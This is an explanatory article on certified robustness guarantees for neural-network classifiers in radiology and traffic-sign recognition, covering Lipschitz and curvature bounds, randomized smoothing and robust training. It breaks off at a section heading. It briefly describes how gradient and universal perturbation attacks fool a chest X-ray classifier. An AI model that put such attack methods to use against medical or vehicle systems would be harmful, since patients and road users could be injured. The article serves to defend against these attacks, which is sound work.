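# Certified robustness guarantees for classifiers in medicine and transport

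## What does a robustness certificate promise, and what does it leave open?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of one particular input. Researchers began working on such proofs about ten years ago because neural networks, the models behind most image recognition, turned out to give wrong answers after changes to an image that no person would notice. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) names autonomous vehicles and radiology assistants among the systems that now depend on such networks, and in both a wrong answer can injure someone.

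### How a classifier decides

Two classifiers serve as examples here. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) trained the first, a common type of network called DenseNet121, to sort chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. The second sorts pictures of traffic signs from a car's camera into "stop", "yield", "speed limit 50" and so on.

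Both work the same way. An image x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of its pixels. The network uses that list to compute a score for each class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. If the X-ray network computes 4.1 for pneumonia, 2.6 for normal and 0.3 for COVID-19, the output is pneumonia. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest, here 1.5.

A loss measures how bad an output is when the true answer is known. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training usually needs a loss that changes more gradually, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin calculated for the correct class instead of the predicted one. If the patient above does have pneumonia, m is 1.5 and the loss is 0. If the lungs are normal, m is 2.6 − 4.1 = −1.5 and the loss is 2.5. Risk is the average loss over the whole population of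 cases, which here means every patient the hospital will ever X-ray, not just the few hundred in a test set.

A perturbation is a change to the input, and the perturbation set contains all the changes that a guarantee covers. The set usually contains every change up to a fixed size ε, measured by a norm, so the inputs it allows fill a norm ball around the original image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 would allow an attacker to change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 or a thousand pixels by 8, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The same change can have very different sizes under the two norms.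 Shifting every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image by 2.1% of the brightness range is a change of only 0.021 under ℓ∞ but about 4.7 under ℓ2.

### Adversarial examples, and why testing does not settle the matter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make the classifier get it wrong. Making one can take little computation. In the fast gradient method, the attacker computes for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Gabriel and Yusuf did this to their X-ray classifier with ε = 0.021, and accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. Their test had only 150 images, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 70%, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* covers an attack that takes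 even less computation per image, in which one fixed pattern, added to any X-ray, succeeded more than 80% of the time. Random noise rarely has such an effect unless it is much larger, which is why ordinary testing can miss the problem.

Attacking one's own classifier before someone else does is worth doing, but a failed attack proves very little. When Gabriel and Yusuf doubled ε to 0.043, accuracy under their one-step attack rose slightly, to 64.0%. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise when ε grows, because the larger ball contains every harmful image in the smaller one. The attack had missed some failures.

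*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that random testing can miss a classifier's failures. If a classifier fails on a fraction p of the allowed inputs and a tester tries N of them at random, the probability of missing every failure is (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million and N is ten thousand, this probability is 99%, so the tester will almost certainly report a flawed classifier as safe. The proof covers random sampling. Gradient attacks search much more effectively, but they too try only a finite number of inputs from a practically endless set.

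*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used new attacks to break seven of the nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year. Accuracy measured under a particular attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, and a stronger attack can lower it.

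### What the proof establishes

A certificate replaces the search with a statement about all the inputs at once. Write f(x) for the class that the classifier outputs on input x. Then f is ε-robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The important word is "every". The statement covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay inside the ball.

A certificate is also a statement about one input x. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, remark that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere. A classifier that ever outputs two different classes has a boundary between them, and an input close to that boundary has neighbours on the other side. So a certificate applies only to a particular patient's X-ray or a particular picture of a stop sign, and the next image needs its own.

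Brau and colleagues distinguish verification from certification, terms that different research communities use inconsistently. In verification, someone chooses a radius in advance ("no pixel changes by more than 2%"), and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the prediction holds for every input within that radius. In certification, a program takes the input and computes a radius within which the prediction holds. A verifier that always reaches a definite answer can also certify, by repeatedly testing a radius and halving the remaining range.

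For a simple linear classifier, the certified radius can be calculated exactly. Suppose the input is two numbers, the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, and a positive score means "pneumonia". At the input (1, 1) the score is 5. A step of length 1 can lower the score by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5, so no shorter step can change the answer. The certified radius is therefore 1, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. Neural networks have no such formula, and most methods for certifying them give a radius that may be smaller than the true distance.

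*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) defines a certified radius as sound if the prediction is constant within it, and as complete if no larger radius has this property. A certificate must be sound to prove anything, while completeness is desirable but not essential. If a method is sound but incomplete, an image without a certificate is not necessarily fragile, because the prediction may be stable and the method too crude to prove it.

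Certificates also differ in how certain they are. *Robust Privacy* (2026) divides the methods into deterministic ones, whose conclusions always hold, and probabilistic ones, which can fail with a small probability α that the user chooses. Randomized smoothing, the main probabilistic method, classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. A larger majority gives a larger radius, and the program abstains when the vote is too close. Because the program estimates the vote from a finite sample, an unlucky sample can make the radius too large. Cohen and colleagues set α at 0.001, which limits the chance of this error to 0.1% per run.

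That 0.1% is the chance, at most, that random sampling of the added noise produces a false certificate. It doesn't measure whether the diagnosis is right. A hospital that certified 10,000 X-rays at this setting could get as many as ten false certificates on average, and nothing in the output would identify them.

### Counting certified cases

Suppose a hospital tests its classifier on ten X-rays with known diagnoses, and a certifier computes an ℓ2 radius for each. The numbers are invented.

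| X-ray | True finding | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pneumonia | pneumonia | 1.4 |
| 2 | normal | normal | 1.1 |
| 3 | pneumonia | pneumonia | 0.9 |
| 4 | normal | normal | 0.7 |
| 5 | normal | normal | 0.6 |
| 6 | pneumonia | pneumonia | 0.4 |
| 7 | normal | normal | 0.2 |
| 8 | pneumonia | pneumonia | 0.1 |
| 9 | pneumonia | normal | 1.2 |
| 10 | normal | pneumonia | 0.3 |

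The classifier labels X-rays 1 to 8 correctly, so accuracy is 80%. Six images (1 to 5, and 9) have a certified radius of at least 0.5, so the certified share at that radius is 60%. Only five of those six are also classified correctly, so the certified robust accuracy is 50%. Researchers usually report this last figure, the share of cases both correctly classified and certified at a given radius. An abstention counts as a failure. Tobler and colleagues call this measure verified robust accuracy, and Cohen and colleagues call it certified test set accuracy.

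The figure can't be interpreted without its radius. At radius 1.0, only X-rays 1 and 2 still qualify, so the figure falls from 50% to 20%. At radius 0, it is the ordinary accuracy. The figure also falls as the radius grows for real classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, even after choosing the best noise level for each radius.

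Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because some uncertified predictions may also be stable. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If an attacker allowed changes of up to 0.5 flips X-ray 8 but fails on X-rays 6 and 7, accuracy under attack is 70% and certified robust accuracy is 50%. True robust accuracy is somewhere from 50% to 70%, because it is still unknown whether another change within the limit could flip X-rays 6 and 7.

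Five of the six certified X-rays are classified correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 83% accuracy "among certified cases". But a method can score highly on this measure while certifying very few cases. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) gives an example from a task where the answer is an angle. At a radius of 0.15 pixels, 95% of test cases were both correct and certified with its method, compared with 2% and 39% for two rival methods. Yet all three scored close to 100% among the cases they certified.

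### Stable does not mean correct

The patient in X-ray 9 has pneumonia, but the classifier outputs "normal" with a certified radius of 1.2, the second largest in the table. The proof correctly shows that the output would still be "normal" after any change up to size 1.2. As Brau and colleagues put it, a model that is confidently wrong at some input stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. To certify correctness, the program would need the true diagnosis at the moment of use, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

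Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the same class. Every prediction it makes can have a certificate, but none of them is useful. They expect such a classifier to have low accuracy, but in screening its accuracy could be high. If 95 patients in 100 are healthy, a program that always outputs "normal" has a certified robust accuracy of 95% at every radius, yet it misses every sick patient. A hospital would therefore want separate certified figures for sick and healthy patients. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) shows that something like this is feasible. For networks that label each pixel of an image, it derives certificates for the rate of missed detections as well as for overall accuracy.

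A certificate also does not show whether someone has already tampered with the image. Cullen and colleagues stress that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, and that an adversarial example can have a certificate of its own. Suppose an attacker has shifted an X-ray by 0.3, turning "pneumonia" into "normal", before it reaches the classifier. The altered image may still have a valid certified radius of 0.2. It cannot have a valid radius of 0.3 or more, because the original image would then lie within that radius and have to share the label. A certificate therefore rules out that tampering changed the prediction only if the attacker's changes were smaller than the radius, and even then the classifier could have been wrong about the original. Cullen and colleagues worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will miss these distinctions.

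### Three claims behind one word

A certificate directly supports the claim that a prediction is stable, for one input, one classifier and one perturbation set. Checking this claim doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a program can do it in daily use, even for patients who have not yet been diagnosed. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* applies this to street scenes, measuring stability from the predictions alone. The claim also has the advantage of being falsifiable. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes, a single valid counterexample inside the certified radius contradicts it.

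Certified robust accuracy is the share of cases in which the classifier's prediction is both correct and certified as stable, so computing it requires labelled cases. For the test images, the figure is a count. For next year's patients, it is an estimate that depends on how many images the hospital tested and how closely the new patients resemble the old ones. It is also an average. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* points out that a figure such as 90% robust accuracy gives no information about the cases that are easiest to attack. The remaining 10% could be spread evenly over all patients, or it could consist largely of children.

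No certificate for a classifier establishes that the whole system is safe in use. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define safety by the harm that a system's behaviour causes to people, property or the environment, whereas a robustness claim has to name a particular component, its expected behaviour and the conditions. Harm can come from outside those conditions. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) observes that research on attacks is often limited to norm balls, while the disturbances cameras meet in practice are rain, fog and people altering the scene. Harm can also come from another component. If the software that finds signs in the camera picture misses a stop sign, the sign classifier never receives an image of it, and the car drives through the junction while all of the classifier's certificates remain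 true. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes more generally that components can each meet their specification and still interact badly.

The system around a classifier can increase robustness as well as reduce it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks, which hide real signs or create false ones, on the sign recognition in commercial cars. The attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall they succeeded much less often than the researchers had expected from tests on academic models. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory by its location, a feature entirely outside the classifier.

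## How is the extra loss under a perturbation bounded by sensitivity to the input?

Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.20 on a patient's X-ray, and an attacker may change the image by up to ε. The excess loss under perturbation is the highest loss in the norm ball of radius ε around the image, minus 0.20. For a large network, finding that highest loss exactly usually takes too much computation, so researchers derive an upper limit from the network's sensitivity to its input. A limit on how fast the loss can rise as the image changes also limits how much a change of size ε can raise it.

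The two-class case shows how this works. Let F(x) be the score for pneumonia minus the score for normal, so the classifier predicts pneumonia when F(x) is positive. Let y be +1 for patients who have pneumonia and −1 for those who don't. The margin for the correct class is then m = yF(x), and the loss is a function of m that never rises as m grows.

### The Lipschitz bound

Write ℓ(x) for the loss at image x, keeping the patient's true condition fixed. The loss is L-Lipschitz if

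|ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for every pair of images x and x′.

Every image in the ball lies within ε of x, so the right-hand side is at most Lε. Therefore

(worst loss in the ball) − ℓ(x) ≤ Lε.

The image affects the loss only through the score, so L can be bounded by the product of two factors. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the score F, and let s be the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the margin. Changing the image by ε moves the score by at most Kε and therefore the loss by at most sKε, so L is at most sK. Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, use this relation to explain why a network's Lipschitz constant governs its sensitivity to attack. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, average the same inequality over the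 population, which shows that the risk under attack is at least the ordinary risk and exceeds it by at most sKε.

The slope s is easy to find. It is 1 for both the hinge loss and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), a smooth version of the hinge that is common in training. K is much harder to find for a neural network because it depends on how all the layers act together.

The product sK often overstates the true sensitivity, because the loss and the network may not be steepest at the same input. The logistic loss has a slope close to 1 only for badly misclassified images, and its slope falls to 0.18 at a margin of 1.5.

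K also depends on the norm. A change δ alters a linear score by the sum of each weight times the change in its input. Under the ℓ2 norm, the score can change by at most ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it can change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 from the previous section therefore has K = 5 under ℓ2 but K = 7 under ℓ∞, and its certified radius at (1, 1) falls from 1 to 5/7, or about 0.71. The gap can be much larger with more inputs. For a linear score on a 224 by 224 image whose weights all have the same absolute value, K is 224 times as large under ℓ∞ as under ℓ2. An attacker can cause the maximum change under ℓ∞ by moving every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, which is why changes of 2% per pixel can do so much damage.

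### The smooth bound

The Lipschitz bound uses the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, even if the loss is nearly flat at the given image. A better bound can start from the slope at that image if there is a limit on how fast the slope changes. The gradient ∇ℓ(x) lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as the pixel brightens. The loss is β-smooth if moving the image by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd.

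The bound comes from walking in a straight line from x to an image at distance ε. After a fraction t of the walk, the distance covered is tε, so the gradient norm is at most ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + βtε. The loss can't climb faster than this per unit of distance. Over the whole walk t averages one half, and the total climb is therefore at most

ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + βε²/2.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives the same inequality for the difference between two class scores. It also gives a rule for combining the curvature of successive functions. For a loss on top of a network, the rule gives β ≤ sB + cK², where B limits how fast the gradient of the score changes and c limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. For the logistic loss, c is 1/4. The K² term means that a steep network produces a strongly curved loss even when the score has no curvature.

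The term ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ alone only estimates the extra loss, because it assumes the loss is linear with the slope it has at x. Any upward curvature makes the true increase larger. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) builds a training loss from this term and describes it as an approximate upper bound, imprecise because of the first-order approximation.

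### A worked example

Suppose the loss is logistic, the score is linear with weights of Euclidean length 2, an image has margin 1.5, and the perturbation has ℓ2 norm at most ε = 0.25.

Linear scores are a rare case in which the largest extra loss has an exact formula. *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (Hayes, Balle and Kumar, 2022) uses this formula in its analysis of training. The most harmful change points directly against the correct class and lowers the margin by ε times the weight norm, here 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The margin drops to 1.0 and the loss rises from 0.201 to 0.313, so the true excess loss is 0.112.

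The slope of the logistic loss at margin 1.5 has magnitude 1/(1 + e^1.5) = 0.182. Multiplying this by the weight norm gives a gradient norm of 0.365, and multiplying that by ε gives a gradient term of 0.091, which is almost a fifth below the actual extra loss.

For the smooth bound, B is 0 because the score is linear, so β = ¼ × 2² = 1. The second term is 1 × 0.25²/2 = 0.031, and the bound is 0.122. The Lipschitz bound is 1 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is more than four times the actual extra loss.

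The order changes with the radius:

| ε | True excess loss | Gradient term | Smooth bound | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.492 | 0.274 | 0.555 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6.300 | 1.459 | 9.459 | 8 |

At ε = 0.75 the worst change brings the margin to zero, so the attacker reaches the decision boundary. At ε = 4 the squared term makes the smooth bound looser than the Lipschitz bound. Both bounds hold at every radius, so one can always compute both and keep the smaller.

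The gradient term can fail much more badly than it does here. For example, a classifier's margin might stay at 1.5 until the change reaches 0.1 in some direction, then fall by 10 for each further unit. The gradient is zero at the original image, so the gradient term predicts no excess loss, but a change of 0.25 brings the margin down to 0 and raises the loss by 0.492. The Lipschitz bound, 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, is loose but still holds. There is no smooth bound, because the gradient jumps at the kink and so no finite β can bound how fast it changes.

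Such kinks are common because many networks use the function max(0, z), known as ReLU, in every layer. These networks have a finite Lipschitz constant but no β. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) replaces ReLU with the smooth curve log(1 + e^(αz))/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows. The slope of this curve changes at a rate of up to α/4, so β grows as the curve gets closer to ReLU.

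### From loss to label

A doctor cares whether the label is right, which the zero-one loss measures directly and the logistic loss does not. But the zero-one loss jumps from 1 to 0 as the margin passes zero. Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that its slope is zero everywhere else, so it gives training no direction in which to improve. Because of the jump, it also has no finite Lipschitz constant L, so the Lipschitz bound does not apply. Brau and colleagues similarly point out that a classifier that ever changes its answer cannot be Lipschitz, although its scores can be.

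One repair is to replace the jump with a ramp. The margin loss is min(1, max(0, 1 − m/γ)), where γ is a positive number chosen in advance. It equals 1 for wrong answers and falls in a straight line to 0 when the margin reaches γ. Its slope is at most 1/γ, and it is never smaller than the zero-one loss. Therefore

worst zero-one loss in the ball ≤ margin loss at x + Kε/γ.

For more than two classes, *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) uses a slope of 2/γ with respect to the whole list of class scores, because the margin is the difference between two scores and both can change.

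If γ equals the margin m at x, the margin loss there is 0 and the right-hand side is Kε/m, which is less than 1 whenever ε < m/K. The zero-one loss can only be 0 or 1, so it must then be 0, and no image in the ball gets the wrong label. The certified radius is therefore m/K, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. If the margin is measured for the predicted class instead, the same argument proves that the prediction is stable. For several classes and the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the radius as the margin divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the full list of scores.

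In the worked example this radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75, the exact distance to the boundary. Bounding the logistic loss instead gives a smaller radius. A wrong label means a loss of at least log 2 = 0.693, and the loss starts at 0.201, so the Lipschitz bound on the loss rules out a wrong label only up to (0.693 − 0.201)/2 = 0.246. The smooth bound on the loss reaches 0.69. Bounding the margin directly is better for certifying a single image because it avoids the curvature of the loss.

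Bounds on the loss are more useful for averages. A surrogate loss is a loss, such as the hinge or the logistic, that stands in for the zero-one loss in training. Write φ(m) for its value at margin m. If any image in the ball has the wrong label, its margin is zero or negative, and its surrogate loss is at least φ(0). Frank uses this to show that the worst zero-one loss in the ball is at most the worst surrogate loss divided by φ(0). Combining this with the Lipschitz bound gives

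share of cases an attacker can turn wrong, or that are wrong already ≤ (average loss + Lε)/φ(0).

With an average logistic loss of 0.10, L = 2 and ε = 0.05, the share of cases that a perturbation could misclassify is at most (0.10 + 2 × 0.05)/0.693, or 29%. This bound is guaranteed for the set of cases averaged, but it is loose and does not identify which patients are at risk.

### Local and global sensitivity

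All these bounds tighten if a smaller constant can replace K. A global Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of possible inputs, including images that look nothing like an X-ray. According to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), the resulting certificate may be very loose because a tight bound on the constant is hard to get and even the exact constant describes only the worst behaviour.

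Hein and Andriushchenko explain that an ideal robust classifier has almost constant scores within each class and changes sharply between classes. Its global Lipschitz constant therefore reflects only the sharp transitions, which may be far from the image in question. They proposed measuring K_R, the steepest slope of the margin within a distance R of the image. If the margin at the image is m, an attacker has to reduce it by m to change the label, which takes a step of at least m/K_R within that distance. K_R may not hold farther away, so the certified radius is the smaller of m/K_R and R.

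A larger R lets the certificate extend further, but it can also raise K_R, which lowers the ratio of the margin to K_R. Suppose the margin is 3. If K_R is 4 within distance 0.5, the ratio is 0.75, but the certificate stops at 0.5. If K_R is 4.5 within distance 0.65, the ratio is 0.67 and the certificate extends to 0.65. If K_R is 6 within distance 1, the ratio and the certificate are both 0.5. One can try many values of R and keep the largest certificate. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones, which can make the certified radius up to eight times larger. Their networks had only one hidden layer, and they note that the computation their method requires rises rapidly with more layers.

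Within the ball of radius 0.25 in the worked example, the logistic loss is steepest where the margin is 1.0. Its slope there is 0.269, so the local constant is 0.538 instead of 2. This lowers the Lipschitz bound from 0.5 to 0.134, close to the smooth bound of 0.122.

Other methods also make the constant more local. Entesari and colleagues fix one of the two inputs at the image and let the other be any input, which removes the need to choose R. For the S-shaped function tanh at the input 2, this "anchored" constant is less than 0.582, while the global constant is 1. Muthukumar and Sulam use the fact that ReLU sets many of a network's internal values to zero. Some of these values stay at zero under any small enough change to the image, so the calculation can leave them out. For typical settings, this gave constants two to three times smaller than the global one.

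The gradient at the image is also local information. For the margin, Entesari and colleagues turn the smooth bound into a certified radius by asking how far one must go before the largest possible fall equals the margin. The radius is

r = (−g + √(g² + 2Bm))/B,

where g is the norm of the margin's gradient at x and B is the limit on how fast that gradient changes. Suppose m is 1.5, g is 2 and the Lipschitz constant is 5. The Lipschitz radius is 0.3. If B is 1, the curvature-based radius is 0.65, more than twice as large. If B is 20, the two are equal, and beyond that the Lipschitz radius is better. B has to be a proven limit, and such limits can be poor for deep networks. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) multiplies together the norms of the layers to obtain its curvature bound, and warns that the result is likely to be loose when there are many of them.

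### Ordinary error and boundary error

Robust error is the share of cases for which at least one image in the ball has the wrong label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts. If the classifier is wrong on the original image, the case counts as ordinary error. If it is right on the original image but wrong on some other image within ε, the decision boundary must pass within reach, and the case counts as boundary error. No case can belong to both groups, and every case of robust error belongs to one of them. Hence

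robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

For the ten invented X-rays in the previous section, ordinary error is 20% and boundary error at radius 0.5 is between 10% and 30%, depending on whether an attacker can change the classifier's predictions for X-rays 6 and 7.

The Lipschitz constant K limits the boundary error. If a correctly classified image has a margin above Kε, no perturbation of size up to ε can cause it to be misclassified, so the boundary error is at most the share of images whose margin lies between 0 and Kε. Training can reduce this share by raising the margins or lowering K. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not reduce it, because both the margins and K grow by the same factor.

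Reducing either ordinary error or boundary error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the true label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no ordinary errors, but every input is within ε of the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an ordinary error of 50% and a boundary error of zero, so its robust error is 50%. Similarly, where X-rays of two different conditions look alike to within ε, no classifier can be both right and robust on all of them.

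Neither part of the error has a useful slope, so Zhang and colleagues bound both with surrogate losses. Their theorem compares the robust error of a classifier with the lowest ordinary error that any classifier could achieve:

robust error − lowest ordinary error ≤ ψ⁻¹(surrogate risk − lowest surrogate risk) + average over cases of the largest φ(F(x)F(x′)/λ) for x′ in the ball.

The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess surrogate risk into a bound on the shortfall in accuracy. For the hinge loss, the bound equals the excess risk. For the exponential loss e^(−m), the bound is much weaker, and an excess risk of 0.02 allows a shortfall in accuracy of up to 0.20.

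The last term covers boundary error. If the classifier gives some x′ in the ball a different label from x, then F(x) and F(x′) have opposite signs, their product is negative, and a loss φ such as the hinge is at least φ(0). If all the scores in the ball are large and have the same sign, the term is small. The positive number λ sets how large the product has to be for this to happen. The term compares two outputs of the classifier and doesn't involve the true label, so developers can train on it with images that no radiologist has read.

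The theorem holds for every data distribution and every measurable score function, which includes any network. The loss φ must never be negative, φ(0) must be at least 1, and φ must be classification-calibrated. A loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever one class is likelier than the other, any score favouring the less likely class has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. The logistic loss in the worked example fails the second condition, because its φ(0) is log 2, or about 0.693. Zhang and colleagues use logarithms to base 2 instead, which makes φ(0) exactly 1.

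They also proved that the bound can't be improved in general, because for losses that tend to zero as the margin grows, some distribution makes the two sides almost equal. In a test on handwritten 1s and 3s, the sides differed by less than 0.007. That test approximated the maximum over the ball with a 20-step attack, so the true right-hand side may be somewhat larger.

### Excess loss is not excess risk

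The left-hand side of that theorem involves the best achievable error, which does not appear in the Lipschitz and smooth bounds. Excess loss under perturbation is the difference between one classifier's losses on two images. Excess risk is the difference between a classifier's average loss and that of the best classifier in its class of models, on the same population. Suppose a classifier has an ordinary risk of 0.30, rising to 0.36 under attack, and the best model in its class has an ordinary risk of 0.10. The classifier's average excess loss under perturbation is 0.06, and its excess risk is 0.20. The program from the previous section that always outputs "normal" has no excess loss under any perturbation, but its excess risk may be very large.

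The second comparison can also be made with both risks measured under attack. Liu and colleagues define adversarial excess risk as a classifier's risk under attack minus the lowest possible risk under attack. If the lowest possible risk under attack is 0.25, the adversarial excess risk in this example is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. Bounding it requires assumptions about the amount of training data and about how well the models can fit the truth. The Lipschitz bound needs neither, because it only limits how much a given classifier's loss can change from one image to another.

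The distinction matters when developers assume that minimising a surrogate loss under attack also minimises robust error, because it may not. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) shows that for every convex margin loss, including the hinge and the logistic, there are distributions where minimising the loss under attack does not guarantee minimal robust error. Frank describes a simple counterexample. Both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball of radius ε, and the classifier gives a tiny positive score everywhere except at the centre, where the score is tiny and negative. An attacker can push any input to the centre or away from it, so robust error is 100%, while a constant classifier would have 50%. Because all the scores are almost zero, the surrogate loss under attack is still almost exactly φ(0), the lowest possible value in this case.

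Frank considers such cases atypical, and proves that for continuous distributions the problem disappears if the best robust classifier is, in a suitable sense, unique. The ramp-shaped margin loss avoids the problem for every distribution when the choice of classifier is unrestricted. For restricted classes of models, however, Awasthi (2021) shows in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that no continuous surrogate works without assumptions about the data. None of this affects a certificate, which does not guarantee that a classifier is the best available, but it does mean that a low training loss under attack is weaker evidence of low robust error than it appears.

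### Training against the bound

If excess loss is roughly ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖, developers can try to reduce it by adding that term, called a gradient penalty, to the training loss. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) explains that where the loss is close to linear around each image, a low loss under attack requires both a good fit to the unperturbed images and a small gradient with respect to the input.

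For years, gradient penalties gave disappointing results. Zhang and colleagues tested an early one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found an accuracy of 95.34% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports much better results for a modern image network on ImageNet. With a gradient penalty, the network classified 51.58% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. Accuracy under the same attacks was 0% with ordinary training and 56.12% with adversarial training, described below. Training with the penalty took about 63% as much computing time as adversarial training.

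They attribute the improvement to smoothness. In a controlled comparison, they replaced the ReLU functions in an older network, ResNet-50, with smooth ones. With ReLU, the gradient penalty severely reduced ordinary accuracy and barely improved robustness. With the smooth functions, it came very close to adversarial training. A plausible explanation from the smooth bound is that a gradient penalty controls the slope at one point, and only a small β ensures that the slope stays similar nearby. The squared term may also help explain why the gap to adversarial training grew from 0.42 percentage points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255, although the adversarially trained model had been trained specifically for 4/255.

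Adversarial training targets the worst loss directly by searching the ball around each training image for the most harmful change and training the network on the altered image. The search usually uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves back into the ball if it has left it. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues derived from their theorem, instead searches for the image whose output differs most from that of the original, and adds this difference to the ordinary loss with weight 1/λ. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A hospital using such a method would have to decide how many extra mistakes on unaltered images to accept in return for the added robustness.

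Neither approach yields a certificate by itself. A gradient penalty omits the βε²/2 term, and it is applied only to training images, so it does not bound the gradient at a new patient's X-ray. In the example with the kink, the gradient at the original image is already zero, so the penalty would have no effect there.

Adversarial training has a different gap. The exact worst surrogate loss, divided by φ(0), would be an upper bound on robust error, but the search, like any attack, can miss the worst image. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues note, while a certificate needs an upper bound. The kink is a problem for this method too, because a gradient search that starts at the original image has zero slope there and never moves. TRADES begins with a small random step, but a step much shorter than 0.1 would still end on the flat part.

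Adversarial training does not reliably make the proven bounds small. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* found that adversarially trained networks still had high curvature unless training also penalised curvature. Without that penalty, a network may be hard to attack even though the best available proof covers only a tiny radius.

Developers can get useful certificates by training with a proven limit on the Lipschitz constant instead of an estimate. Krishnan and colleagues impose a hard limit on the constant while minimising the ordinary loss, and prove that the best classifier under this constraint respects the limit. They also show that any required level of performance implies a minimum sensitivity, set by the loss function and the data, that no training method can go below. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* describes a related approach in which training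 controls the constant and includes the certification procedure in the loss. The network then learns to produce margins that are large relative to a known Lipschitz constant, so dividing the margin by the constant gives a valid radius that is large enough to be useful.

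## How is a certificate computed for a neural network?

Unlike a linear score, a neural network has no exact formula for its certified radius, so researchers use one of three other methods. They can build the network so that they know its Lipschitz constant in advance, classify many noisy copies of the input and take the most common label, or run a verifier on a trained network.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

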